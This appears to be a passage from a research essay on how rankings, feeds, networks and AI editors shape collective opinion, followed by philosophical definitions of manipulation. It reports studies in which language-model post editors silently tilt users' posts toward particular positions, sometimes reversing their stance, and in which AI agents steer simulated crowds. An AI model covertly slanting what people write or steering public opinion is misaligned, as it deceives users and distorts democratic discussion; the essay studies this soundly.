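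The experiments are good evidence that order can matter a great deal to people who know very little about the candidates. Most of the Americans were choosing between candidates in an Australian election, the mock search engine was almost their only source of information, and they stated their final preference straight after using it. The shift was smaller in India, where the participants were real voters in a real campaign. Some of the same researchers ran the 2017 replication, and none of these studies shows that a real search engine favoured anyone. Order may matter far less where people have established tastes. In the e-book experiments by Salvi and colleagues, moving sponsored books up the search results hardly changed which ones readers took.

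### Switching the feed off, and switching it on

Unlike the mock search engine, social media feeds are often personalised, and they promote whatever keeps people engaged. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which these two features together polarised the audience and led it towards more ideologically extreme content. But real users also have friends, newspapers and long-held opinions, so researchers have tried changing real feeds.

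During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta altered the feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users. Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some users a chronological feed for three months, in a study of more than 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues cut the content that 23,377 Facebook users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. Another study removed reshared posts. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions change, and later papers report that all three changed what people saw but none detectably changed political polarisation. The results were fairly precise, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects larger than about 0.12 standard deviations, where one standard deviation is the typical distance of a person's answer from the average.

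*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of switching a feed algorithm on as well as off, which the Meta studies had not done. In the summer of 2023, when X let users choose between a chronological feed and an algorithmic one, the researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to one of the two and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. They could measure both effects because 24 percent of the participants had been on the chronological feed beforehand.

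Switching it off changed no political attitudes, but switching it on moved people towards more conservative positions. They were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Volodymyr Zelensky, the president of Ukraine. On an index of all the questions about policy and current news, they shifted by 0.12 standard deviations. Party loyalty and affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than the other) did not change.

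Other researchers have built their own rankings and used a browser extension to apply them to people's feeds. Tiziano Piccardi and colleagues (2025) did this on X for ten days with 1,256 people, moving posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms up or down. Moving the posts up made people feel colder towards the other party, and moving them down made people feel warmer, by about two points on a 100-point scale in each case.

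Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, used the same technique on a larger scale. They followed 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 election, comparing the platforms' own rankings with five alternatives. One alternative promoted posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning and demoted insults and outrage. Another added news from politically varied sources. Across all five, affective polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations. This includes a 1.5-point fall, on a 100-point scale, in the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in the US, so the fall is equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of growth.

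The result is only narrowly statistically significant. Seven of the ten outcomes that Stray and colleagues had chosen in advance, including support for partisan violence and knowledge of the news, did not change significantly. People in the treated groups also spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit, slightly more on X, and reported slightly worse experiences overall.

### Why the results differ

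The polarisation results conflict less than they seem to. The effect Stray and colleagues found in 2024, 0.027 standard deviations, is far too small for the Meta studies to have ruled out, so it is compatible with their finding of "no detectable effect" in 2020. The interventions also differed. A chronological feed removes the algorithm's choices but leaves plenty of hostile posts in place, whereas Piccardi and colleagues moved those posts specifically. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on affective polarisation when they switched users between the two ordinary feeds on X.

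The effect on policy opinions is harder to reconcile with the earlier results. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that the algorithm has a lasting influence on whom people follow. People who switched to the algorithmic feed began following more conservative political activists, and would have kept seeing posts from those accounts even if they had later switched back. If so, the Meta studies turned the algorithm off after it had already influenced whom participants followed. This would explain why leaving a platform has sometimes had political effects when switching to a chronological feed has not.

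The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive. The effects of switching the algorithm on come from about 1,200 people who had chosen the chronological feed over X's default. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar characteristics, but people who choose that setting may also respond differently to what they read, and random assignment cannot remove that difference. The platforms and periods studied also differ. In 2024, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that Meta had made emergency changes to its algorithm around the 2020 election to limit misinformation. The chronological feed was therefore compared with an unusually restrictive version of the algorithm, which may have made the usual version look less influential than it was.

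### From changed opinions to a changed outcome

The feed experiments compare individuals with one another while everybody else goes on posting as before, so none of them shows that a feed changed an election, or even the overall state of opinion on a platform. If 20 percent of voters use a platform and its feed moves 5 percent of those users to the other side of some question, opinion in the whole electorate moves by one percentage point, provided nothing else happens. But users who have changed their minds may persuade their friends, politicians may write different posts once a different kind of post does well, and the other side may notice and campaign harder.

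Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot measure these indirect effects. They predict that the effects would make a platform-wide change more powerful, partly because less polarised users share less polarising content and partly because writers would adapt to the new ranking. This seems plausible, but effects on groups can even run in the opposite direction from effects on individuals. In an example from Salganik and Watts, people who see a higher asking price usually value an item more highly, yet in real auctions a low starting price can lead to a higher final price.

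Directly observing a change in a collective outcome requires several separate groups, each treated as a single observation. Music Lab did this, which is why it needed over 14,000 people to produce sixteen worlds. Muchnik and colleagues came close on a small scale, since many voters together determine a comment's final rating, but they did not show that the discussion as a whole came out differently. The equivalent for political opinion would be to give whole towns or countries different feeds, which a platform could do but outside researchers cannot. The existing experiments therefore show that what people see can change collective results for songs and comments, but for political opinion they show only that feeds can change individuals' views.

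### Signs of steering, and what looks like it

An investigator can start by comparing what a ranking shows people with what they would see under another one. Gauthier and colleagues had some participants record the first 100 posts in both of their feeds. Posts from news organisations were 58 percent less common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, posts from political activists were 27 percent more common, and conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. (The comparison covers only the selection of posts. Text that the platform itself generates, as in X's "Explain this post" feature, needs an audit of its own.)

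A tilt like this doesn't show that anybody intended it. Posts in the algorithmic feed had about 13,200 likes on average, compared with 2,800 in the chronological feed, and a ranking designed only to maximise likes will favour whichever side currently gets more of them. An earlier study found that Twitter's algorithm favoured right-wing content when it was introduced in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

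The investigator can also look for items that are more popular than they deserve. She shows the items to a new group in random order and without popularity counts, as in Music Lab's independent condition, and compares the new ranking with the original. A mismatch is weak evidence of steering, because honest counts produced large mismatches in Music Lab without anyone steering. Mismatches that consistently favour one side are stronger evidence. If ten contests are evenly matched and independent of each other, a side named in advance will win all ten by chance about once in a thousand times. Contests that share an audience are not independent, so real cases need more than ten.

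An investigator who begins with the songs or slogans that took off is more likely to mistake ordinary fashion for steering. *The Effect of Selection Bias in Studies of Fads and Fashions* used simulations and data on real cultural practices to show that studying only things that rose and fell like fads exaggerates how much popularity drives people's choices. The investigator should therefore sample from everything that was available at the start, including items nobody remembers.

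Real news can also move a whole population in the same direction within days. Its effects should appear on many platforms at once, whereas the effects of a change in one platform's ranking should appear there first and across unrelated subjects at about the same time. A randomised comparison is better at separating the two, because both groups are exposed to the same news. All the users Gauthier and colleagues studied heard about the investigations into Trump that summer, so the news alone cannot explain why the two groups diverged.

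An unsteered feed to compare with is the hardest thing to find. After seven weeks, people who had switched to X's algorithmic feed had 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts in their chronological feeds than people who had never switched. An investigator who started then and treated the chronological feed as neutral would attribute the extra posts to the users' own choices and underestimate the algorithm's effect.

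## Steering through how opinions spread

Stray and colleagues changed what thousands of people saw, but they could not measure how those people then influenced others. Researchers who study opinion dynamics try to calculate that effect. They write a rule for how a person's opinion responds to the opinions around her, apply it to everyone in a network, and repeat it many times. In several of these models, a slant too small to matter in any one exchange grows as people pass it on.

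*Speaking of Opinions*, a review by Estrada, Glendinning and Nugent (2026), explains that a manipulator in a model of how opinions spread usually influences opinions directly, works through a few leaders, or changes who interacts with whom. The "Improve my post" button differs slightly because it changes what people say to one another.

### People who listen but stay a little stubborn

In 1974 the statistician Morris DeGroot modelled a group whose members keep replacing their opinions with an average of the opinions around them. Groups in his model tend to end in complete agreement, which real groups seldom do. In 1990 the sociologist Noah Friedkin and the mathematician Eugene Johnsen let each person stay partly attached to the opinion she started with. If 0 means firmly against something and 1 means firmly in favour, their rule is:

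next opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ) × average of neighbours' current opinions

A person's neighbours are the people whose opinions reach her, and she may give some of them more weight than others. Her stubbornness is a number λ between 0 and 1.

Suppose Dora starts at 0.2 and Emil at 0.8, each listens only to the other, and λ is 0.5 for both. After one round both are at 0.5. In the next round their initial opinions pull them apart again, to 0.35 and 0.65. The swings get smaller, and the two settle at 0.4 and 0.6.

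Their average is 0.5 throughout. The average also stays constant in a group of any size if everyone is equally stubborn and influence is balanced, meaning that each person has the same total influence on the others. Conversation in such a group brings opinions closer together without changing their average, so any change in the average must have another cause.

### Adding an editor

Tsirtsis and colleagues put an AI system between the neighbours. A person with opinion *x* writes a post, the AI edits it, and her readers see a post that expresses *f*(*x*) instead:

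*f*(*x*) = *mx* + (1 − *m*)ν

Here ν is the opinion that the AI leaves unchanged, and *m*, also between 0 and 1, is how much of the writer's own opinion the AI keeps. If *m* = 0.9 and ν = 0.7, the AI moves every post a tenth of the way towards 0.7. A post at 0.48 moves to 0.502, and a post at 0.9 moves to 0.88.

Putting the edited posts into Friedkin and Johnsen's rule gives:

next opinion = λ × initial opinion + (1 − λ)*m* × neighbours' average + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*) × ν

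With λ = 0.2, each person gives 20 percent of the weight to her own initial opinion, 72 percent to her neighbours' opinions and 8 percent to ν. Tsirtsis and colleagues compare the AI to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everybody and whose own opinion never changes.

The effect on the whole population is easy to work out if influence is balanced and everyone is equally stubborn. The average of what people hear is then the average of what people post. Write x̄₀ for the initial average and x̄ for the final one. Once opinions have settled, another round changes nothing, so:

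x̄ = λx̄₀ + (1 − λ)[*m*x̄ + (1 − *m*)ν]

Solving for x̄ and subtracting x̄₀ gives the shift:

x̄ − x̄₀ = (1 − λ) / [λ + (1 − λ)(1 − *m*)] × (1 − *m*)(ν − x̄₀)

The last part, (1 − *m*)(ν − x̄₀), is the one-off bias, the average change the editor would make if everyone posted their initial opinion once. The fraction in front is a multiplier that comes from people influencing one another.

Suppose the population leans slightly against a proposal, with x̄₀ = 0.48. The one-off bias is 0.1 × 0.22 = 0.022, and the multiplier is 0.8 / 0.28, or about 2.86. The average therefore rises by about 0.063 to 0.543, past the midpoint. The rise is gradual, reaching 0.498, 0.510 and 0.519 in the first three rounds, because the editor tilts posts by people whom earlier tilted posts have already influenced.

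The editor gets only 8 percent of each person's attention, but the editor's opinion makes up 29 percent of the final average. This is because neighbours, who get 72 percent of the attention, only pass on what came from somewhere else. The final average therefore comes entirely from people's initial opinions, which have a weight of 20, and the editor's opinion, which has a weight of 8, so the editor's share is 8/28.

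An average above 0.5 does not guarantee a majority in favour. Three people at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.9 have an average of 0.57, and two of them would vote against. But if most people are close to the midpoint, a shift of 0.063 could easily change the result.

The answer depends heavily on stubbornness. Keeping the other numbers the same gives:

| Stubbornness (λ) | Multiplier | Final average |
|---|---|---|
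| 0.05 | 6.55 | 0.624 |
| 0.2 | 2.86 | 0.543 |
| 0.5 | 0.91 | 0.500 |
| 0.8 | 0.24 | 0.485 |

The network amplifies the bias only if *m*(1 − λ) is greater than λ, which here means λ must be below about 0.47. If people are more stubborn than that, the lasting effect is smaller than the one-off bias.

The multiplier is also larger when an editor changes each post less. With λ = 0.2, an editor that moves posts halfway to ν has a multiplier of 1.33, while one that moves them a hundredth of the way has a multiplier of 3.85. The first editor still shifts opinion much further in total, but an auditor who judges editors by their effect on single posts will underestimate the long-run effect by the largest proportion when the edits are small.

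### Whether language models tilt what they edit

Tsirtsis and colleagues tested whether real AI editors lean to one side. They gave nine language models from five families thousands of short texts that people had written on 13 contested topics. They asked the models to turn arguments into posts, or to improve existing Twitter posts, while keeping the user's voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 to 1 before and after the edit.

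The models tilted posts on most topics, largely in the same directions. Gemma 3 12B, a small model from Google, shifted posts in favour of feminism, abortion, action on climate change, Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, and against atheism. Since it shifted posts in favour of both Clinton and Trump, its tilt can't be simply left-wing or right-wing. Part of the tilt may come from a tendency to make any post sound more positive about its subject. That can't be the whole explanation, because the models also tended to move arguments about the death penalty towards opposing it.

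These results leave out posts that changed sides, on the reasonable assumption that users would not publish a post that contradicted their views. Depending on the model, between 17 and 61 percent of posts against feminism came back reading as favourable to it, while no more than about 4 percent went the other way. A sarcastic post that called climate change a hoax came back with a hashtag demanding climate action. Including these reversals does not change the overall pattern much.

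The main weakness of these results is that software did all the scoring. Its scores matched human labels on about 87 percent of the Twitter posts but only 82 percent of those about feminism, and it may be more likely than a person to mistake a cheerful tone for support. One check suggests that the scores do measure something real. When the researchers told Gemma that it held conservative or liberal views, its tilt moved in the expected direction, and on abortion the tilt weakened and then reversed as the instruction became more conservative. An operator can evidently change an editor's ν with one sentence, and when the researchers audited a feature on X, they traced a slant to a single line of its instructions.

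A model's stated opinions don't reliably predict which way it tilts the posts it edits. The two were only moderately correlated (0.41), and the models spoke well of atheism but edited posts against it.

### From single posts to a network

Tsirtsis and colleagues then used these measured tilts in a 100-round simulation. They took the real links among 81,306 Twitter users, gave each user an initial opinion and a level of stubbornness, and let a fraction of the users run every post through Gemma. The simulation used the curve that best fitted Gemma's actual edits, rather than the straight-line formula.

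In one set of runs, the average user began slightly opposed to abortion and stayed opposed if nobody used the editor. The more users adopted it, the further the average moved in favour. When 60 percent of users adopted it, the long-run shift was up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. The shift was largest when users were not stubborn, the two sides were almost equal in size, and the editor favoured the smaller one. Simulations on parts of the Facebook and Google Plus networks gave similar results.

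The figure of 8.9 is a maximum. It is also a ratio, so it can describe a fairly modest movement if the one-off bias is tiny. In the balanced formula, the multiplier can't exceed (1 − λ)/λ, so reaching 8.9 would require people to give their initial opinions only about a tenth of the weight. The formula doesn't strictly apply to the Twitter network, which isn't balanced, but the comparison suggests that the largest multipliers require very impressionable users.

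The simulation used real links between users but assigned them invented opinions at random, whereas real users tend to follow people who agree with them. It also assumed that users who adopted the editor accepted every edit, though real users reject some.

In the simulation, the woman who publishes a livelier post keeps her own opinion and only her readers change theirs. But Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023) found that writing with an opinionated language model can change the writer's views as well. Including this effect in the simulation would give the editor more influence.

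### What researchers have tested on people

Friedkin and Johnsen's rule has done fairly well in tests on human groups. Tsirtsis and colleagues cite tests on small discussion groups, book clubs and the negotiations that led to the 2015 Paris climate agreement. These tests concern people influencing each other, but nobody has yet measured the effect of an AI editor on opinion across a real network. Tsirtsis and colleagues say that this would take a large study on a live platform.

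Experimental evidence suggests that a network of people can amplify a bias. In *Bias amplification in experimental social networks is reduced by resampling*, Hardy, Thompson and colleagues (2022) briefly showed 2,400 people a display of 100 blue and green dots and asked which colour was more common. They paid for correct answers. Some participants also earned money for every dot of one colour, whatever they answered, which gave them a reason to hope for more dots of that colour but no reason to lie about what they saw.

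People who judged alone chose the colour they were hoping for 56.2 percent of the time, when an unbiased person would choose it half the time. Other participants saw how many people in an earlier group of eight had chosen each colour, and their own answers were passed to the next group. They chose the hoped-for colour 61.8 percent of the time, so the excess over one half nearly doubled, from 6.2 to 11.8 percentage points. Much as in the model, the bias grew because each group learned from answers that already contained it.

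The network also made people more accurate, raising correct answers from 60.8 to 64.6 percent among those with a favoured colour. Social influence amplified both the evidence in the dots and the bias. In a second experiment, with 2,464 people, Hardy and colleagues selected which earlier answers each person saw, so that those answers better represented an unbiased population. This reduced the amplification of bias and kept the gain in accuracy, so choosing what people hear from one another can evidently improve a group's judgement as well as distort it.

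The experiment measured a bias that participants already had, on a nonpolitical question with a right answer. It supports the idea that slants can accumulate from one group to the next, but it gives no reason to expect a multiplier of 2.86, let alone 8.9, on a subject such as abortion.

### Changing who hears whom

An influencer can also change who hears each message without changing the message itself. Stewart, Mosleh and colleagues (2019), in *Information gerrymandering and undemocratic decisions*, tested this in a voting game with 2,520 people. Each game had 24 players split into two equal parties. For four minutes, players could keep changing their intended vote while watching a poll of a few other players. If a party ended with more than 60 percent of the vote, its members received the full prize and the other party's members received a smaller one. If neither party did, nobody received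 anything.

Players therefore wanted their own party to win but preferred losing to a deadlock. According to MIT News' *How "information gerrymandering" influences voters*, they almost always backed their own party when the poll predicted victory or deadlock, but about half switched when it predicted defeat.

An organiser can place the links between players as a mapmaker draws district boundaries to favour one party. Suppose there are 12 yellow and 12 purple players, and each player sees a poll of six others and appears in six polls. Each party then makes 72 appearances in total. If the organiser spreads the appearances evenly, everyone sees three yellow and three purple players. She can instead show four yellow and two purple players to all the yellow players and half the purple ones, 18 people in total. This uses up yellow's 72 appearances, so the other six purple players see only members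 of their own party.

Three quarters of the players now see a poll in which yellow is winning, although the parties are the same size and every player is equally visible. Purple has wasted half its influence on people who already agreed with it. Each poll accurately shows what six people intend to do, and the players know it covers only some of the group. A player is misled only if she assumes those six are typical of the whole group.

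Stewart and colleagues measure this advantage with the influence gap. If at least half of a player's poll belongs to her own party, her score is that share. Otherwise, it is the negative of the other party's share. The gap is the difference between the two parties' average scores. In the example, every yellow player scores 2/3. Half the purple players score −2/3 and the other half score 1, so their average is 1/6 and the gap is 1/2 in yellow's favour.

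In the experiments, a gap of that size gave the favoured party an average of 57 percent of the vote, with a margin of error from 53 to 60 percent. That party also won outright more often than its rival. In another version, the researchers replaced some players with six bots that never changed their vote and placed the bots where they would help one side. That side averaged 53 percent, but it did not win significantly more often.

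When both parties arranged the links to their own advantage, neither gained votes, but groups reached a decision far less often. The share of games that either party won fell from 55 to 15 percent, and when both sides used bots, every game ended in deadlock.

This is direct evidence that the placement of links can change a collective decision, but it comes from a four-minute game in which players knew little beyond the poll and could earn money by switching sides. Unlike the players, voters in a real election don't lose a prize if nobody reaches 60 percent. The effect seems most relevant to legislatures and committees, where members often prefer a compromise to no decision.

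Stewart and colleagues also found influence gaps in six of eight European legislative chambers and in networks of American political discussion online. Some were as large as the gaps that moved the vote by more than 10 percent in their model. But the gaps can arise without anyone planning them, and no one can tell from these data whether they changed any law or election.

Other experiments show that the effect of changing links in a network depends on which links change. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, bots suggested new connections to people playing a game about contributing to a common fund, mostly without the players knowing that bots were involved, and cooperation rose. *Bringing leaders of network subgroups closer together does not facilitate consensus* reports a plausible intervention that failed.

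### Crowds of simulated people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers use language models instead. In *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable*, He, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave language models the profiles of real Reddit users and had them discuss political topics. They then added AI agents that always argued against the majority view.

A few such agents among 200 simulated people made no detectable difference. Once there were enough agents, the majority view began to lose support, and adding more agents reduced its support further. Even one agent had a large effect on a smaller group if everyone saw its posts. If the agents left early, opinion mostly went back to where it would have been, but after a longer campaign the change lasted after they left. The same campaign converted about a third of the population on one topic and almost nobody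 on another.

The evidence does not fully support He and colleagues' conclusion that AI agents make collective beliefs "programmable". Their simulated people are themselves language models, which may give way to repeated argument more or less readily than humans do. The large differences between topics also count against reliable control. The researchers call their results illustrative, and the most useful is probably the suggestion that a temporary campaign can have a lasting effect. Anyone investigating after the campaign ended would find only simulated people persuading one another.

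### What would change the predictions

People differ in how readily they follow others, but the simple formula gives everyone the same λ. In the experiment described in *Collective patterns of social diffusion are shaped by individual inertia and trend-seeking*, people played in groups of twelve with bots committed to a minority choice, and these differences affected how change spread. Stubbornness may also vary with the situation. In one version of Tsirtsis and colleagues' simulation, people became less stubborn as the opinions they heard moved further from their own initial ones. The shift towards the AI's opinion was smaller in this version, not larger as one would expect from the formula.

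Competing sources can cancel each other out. Suppose half the users have an editor with ν = 0.7 and the other half have one with ν = 0.3. In the balanced network with λ = 0.2 and *m* = 0.9, the two editors together act like one with ν = 0.5, and the average rises only from 0.48 to 0.486. Having different editors protects much less if they all lean the same way, as the models in the post-editing study largely did. The formula also leaves out campaigns, newspapers and real events, which compete for people's attention.

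A different network can change the result even if people behave the same way. In *Predicting Voting Outcomes in the Presence of Communities*, Bara, Lev and Turrini (2022) simulated the voters from Stewart and colleagues' game in networks of close-knit communities. The influence gap no longer predicted the winner when the parties started out equal, and if one party started with more supporters, counting each party's initial supporters predicted the result better than the gap did. Someone who planned a campaign around the influence gap could therefore fail in such a network, and an auditor who relied on the gap could raise a false alarm.

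The share of people who use the editor can be a poor measure of its reach, because some people have more influence than others. If everyone gives half their attention to one celebrity, and only the celebrity uses the editor, it slants half of what everyone reads.

The rule for how people respond to disagreement may be wrong. In bounded confidence models, which Estrada and colleagues also review, people ignore any opinion too far from their own. Suppose the limit is 0.2 and a group of like-minded people are all at 0.25. They would ignore an advertisement at 0.7. But if an editor with ν = 0.7 and *m* = 0.9 rewrites their posts to one another, each of them sees posts at 0.295, which is close enough to her own opinion for her to accept. In the usual version of this model nobody is stubborn, so the whole group moves a tenth of the remaining distance towards 0.7 in every round and crosses the midpoint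 of the scale, 0.5, in the eighth. An AI that edits what friends say to one another could therefore influence people who would ignore an AI that addressed them directly.

An investigator can measure *m* and ν quite well by running a varied set of posts through the editor. Estimating λ is much harder, because she would have to follow the same people over time and separate their neighbours' influence from everything else that happened to them. In the worked example, the final average is 0.62, well in favour of the proposal, if λ is 0.05, but exactly at the midpoint if λ is 0.5. Without a good estimate of λ, she could therefore be unable to tell whether the editor would change the majority, even if she knew precisely how it changes each post.

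## Testing definitions of manipulation made for individuals

An investigator who has shown that an arrangement changed an outcome still needs a definition to decide whether anyone manipulated anyone. Philosophers have proposed many, nearly all of them about one person influencing another. A drafter would naturally start with these, because decades of argument over counterexamples have made them more precise than everyday usage. To see how far they extend to groups, it helps to apply each of them to the same four cases:

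- *The ordered vote.* Ann (A > B > C), Ben (B > C > A) and Cara (C > A > B) vote sincerely, and the chair gets A by putting B against C first. The members know the order but not why she chose it.
- *The undisclosed default.* A city puts every household on a clean electricity tariff that costs slightly more than the old one. Its letter gives the price and explains how to leave, but doesn't mention that the city chose this default because most people keep whatever they start with.
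- *The inverted chart.* A music website turns its popularity ranking upside down, as Salganik and Watts did in their experiment, but here the owner wants to sell the songs.
- *The post editor.* An AI tool slants every post slightly towards one side of an issue, and each writer approves the new version. The company may have chosen the slant or may be unaware of it.

The vote also needs a version in which everyone is fully informed. Suppose the chair announces that she wants A, reads out everyone's ranking, and says she has picked an order that makes A win even if the members vote as cleverly as they can. She puts A against C first. Cara would like to vote for C, but C would then lose to B, her last choice, so she votes for A. Ann also votes for A, which then beats B. Ben and Cara both prefer C to A, and both foresaw the result. They could agree to back C in both rounds, but Cara knows that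 Ben would do better by breaking the agreement and choosing B in the final vote.

### Influence that bypasses reason

Manipulation seems to be the opposite of rational persuasion, so one natural definition is influence that bypasses a person's reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy supports this with the example of subliminal advertising. If it worked as well as people imagine, a message that made people buy a drink without thinking about it would clearly manipulate them. Robert Noggle, who wrote the entry and defends a different definition, objects that hardly any real tactics work this way. Nagging and guilt trips, for example, give their targets plenty to think about. If "bypassing" covers every non-rational influence, the definition also counts frightening pictures of what smoking does and dressing up for a job interview as manipulation.

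Some philosophers therefore say that manipulation makes reasoning worse rather than bypassing it. In Massimo Renzo's version, a manipulator intentionally exploits a person's ability to reason and act, so that the person responds badly to her reasons.

The default fits the original definition best, since a household that never opens the letter keeps the tariff without any reasoning. The inverted chart fits Renzo's definition, because visitors sensibly treat popularity as a sign of quality and the owner uses that to lead them to the wrong songs. Readers of edited posts similarly treat what their friends write as a guide to what their friends think. But Renzo's definition requires an intention to make people respond badly to their reasons, which the company may lack, so the post editor fits only if one stretches the definition.

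In the ordered vote, Ben reasons badly because he doesn't look ahead, and the chair benefits. One could stretch Renzo's definition to cover this, although the chair exploits a weakness that Ben already had. In the disclosed version, A still wins even though all three members respond to their reasons as well as anyone could, so the chair has no weakness to exploit.

Moti Gorin has argued that manipulation needn't damage reasoning even between two people. In his example, which an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes, James will inherit a fortune if Jacques dies. James knows Jacques believes that life without God would be meaningless, so he gives him rational arguments that God does not exist. Jacques accepts them and kills himself, as James had hoped. If this is manipulation, a manipulator can rely entirely on the victim's good reasoning, as the chair does.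 But James changed what Jacques believed and did, while the chair in the original vote changed neither for any member.

### Influence that stays hidden

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not conscious of and could not easily become conscious of if they tried. Klenk (2022), who opposes this view, gives the best case for it in *(Online) Manipulation*. Coercion takes away a person's choice, and a manipulator also seems to control what people do. But if people go along knowingly and willingly, it is hard to say what is wrong, and if they go along unwillingly, it looks like coercion. Secrecy could solve this problem, since people can willingly do what a manipulator wants because they don't know he is steering them.

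This definition plainly covers the inverted chart. It also covers the default, because households can see which tariff they are on without noticing that the default influences them. It covers a post editor whose slant is accidental, because the definition as stated depends on what people can notice, not on what anyone planned. Readers can't tell that software has altered a friend's post. The writer can compare her draft with the edited version, but she sees only one small change, not the pattern across millions of posts.

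The ordered vote is harder to classify. Members can see the order but not the chair's reason for choosing it. A member who knew the others' rankings could work out the order's effect on paper in a few minutes. Whether she "could not easily become conscious" of the influence therefore depends on how much she knows about her colleagues, and the definition clearly doesn't apply after full disclosure.

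Klenk's main objection is that some manipulation is obvious. In an example he takes from Anne Barnhill, Mike doesn't want his daughter Janice to visit New York, so he makes her feel guilty enough to cancel by repeatedly telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. Janice may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk also argues that the definition makes manipulation depend too much on the victim. A salesman's trick would not count as manipulation if the buyer saw through it, even though the salesman did nothing differently. The result is even stranger for a population. If half a city reads a newspaper article explaining how defaults work, a letter that relies on a default manipulates only the other half.

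### Trickery, and by whose standards

In 1996 Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to lead someone astray by moving her beliefs, desires or emotions away from certain ideals. On his account, beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should match what a person thinks she has reason to do, and emotions should draw attention to what matters most. The account is attractive because it treats lying as one of several kinds of manipulation. Shakespeare's Iago, for example, manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and also a jealousy that the facts don't justify.

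People disagree about which emotions and desires are appropriate, so Noggle's account has to specify whose standards count. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, explains why Noggle chose the influencer's. There may be no objective standard for the right amount of fear. If the recipient's standard counted, an influencer who didn't know that standard could never tell whether she was manipulating. Using the influencer's standard also preserves the parallel with lying, since a liar says what she believes to be false.

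A drawback is that sincere influencers are never manipulators. Noggle accepts this for a racist who sincerely believes that the racial fears he spreads are justified. Werner finds it much less plausible for a racist school principal who speaks condescendingly to a student to make her afraid and stop her thinking clearly, which he believes is the ideal state for someone like her. Werner also imagines Egon, who thinks other people are in their ideal state when their beliefs and feelings serve him. Under this definition, Egon manipulates no one, even when he deceives people or plays on their emotions for his own benefit, because he never moves them away from what he considers ideal.

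This is a serious defect in a definition meant for an agreement with an AI system. If a system thought people were best off with whatever opinions made them easiest to govern, it could lead a whole country to those opinions without manipulating anyone under this definition.

As worded, the definition in Noggle's 2025 book *Manipulation* avoids the problem because it does not mention the influencer's ideals. It defines manipulation as influence that works by introducing a mistake into the mental states or processes of the person influenced. It also covers pressure, because Noggle counts giving in against one's better judgement as a mistake.

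The inverted chart gives people false beliefs about popularity, so it clearly counts as trickery. The default fits only loosely. A household that wants the cheaper tariff but never switches has perhaps made a mistake, but one with no preference has not. Readers of edited posts get a slightly false picture of their friends' views, though their own opinions may end up no worse than before. On the 1996 definition, whether the post editor counts as manipulative would also depend on what the company believed. The ordered vote doesn't fit at all. Ben's short-sightedness is a mistake, but the chair did not introduce it, and in the disclosed version nobody makes a mistake.

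### Pressure

Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a patient who takes a drug because his doctor has made clear she will be upset if he refuses. She has neither convinced nor forced him. The example illustrates the view that manipulation lies between persuasion and coercion and works by making people worse off if they refuse. This view accounts well for nagging, peer pressure and emotional blackmail, which needn't involve secrecy or deception. Most of its supporters think pressure is only one kind of manipulation, so they wouldn't mind if the view missed some of the four cases.

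Defining manipulation as pressure does miss most of these cases. A visitor who ignores the music chart loses nothing, and neither does a reader who disagrees with an edited post. Leaving the default tariff takes a few minutes, which hardly counts as pressure, though it would if the city required a notarised form.

Disclosure has the opposite effect here. The original vote puts no pressure on anyone, but in the disclosed version Cara has to abandon her favourite or end up with her last choice, which could be called pressure. But with these three rankings, every order puts one of the members in that position if they look ahead. If B meets C first, Ben has to vote against his favourite, and if A meets B first, Ann does. So if Cara's position is enough for manipulation, no chair could choose an order without manipulating one of the members. The disclosed version also gives Ben his last choice,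 although he can vote as he likes.

### Carelessness and concealed intentions

Other definitions focus on the influencer's state of mind. According to Klenk, manipulation is careless influence. A manipulator tries to get someone to do, think or feel something without caring whether his method shows her any reasons she may have to do so. Mike would have used guilt to get Janice to stay at home whether or not it showed her a good reason to stay. This definition covers both obvious and hidden manipulation, because it depends on what the influencer does and not on whether the victim notices. Klenk doesn't assume that manipulation is always wrong, and he thinks it often isn't when parents do it to small children.

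The default is a clear case of careless influence. Klenk includes people who arrange choices for others' benefit if they use a method because it works and not because it gives people more insight. The city could admit to this and still argue that it did the right thing. The owner of the music website is careless in the same way. The post editor qualifies if the company wants readers to move towards one side, but an accidental slant seems not to qualify, because the definition requires someone to aim at a result.

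The chair doesn't care whether the order of votes reveals any reason to prefer A. But she doesn't use the order to get any particular member to do anything, since in the original version they all vote on each pair as they would have anyway. If the committee could be the one she influences, Klenk's definition would cover the vote. It would even cover the disclosed version, because her announcement reveals her plan without giving the committee any reason to choose A. For Cara as an individual, the disclosed version is not careless influence, because the chair's plan depends on Cara seeing why she should vote for A.

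Gregory Whitfield instead defines manipulation by concealed intentions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him, a manipulator tries to make someone want or do something other than what he takes her to want or intend, and uses methods that obscure his intentions towards her and let him deny them. The argument is that people may know someone is trying to influence them but still fail to resist because they misjudge his motives. The definition suits politics, where a candidate who sends a coded message can claim to have meant something else. Noggle replies that a teenager who manipulates by nagging for a new phone hides nothing.

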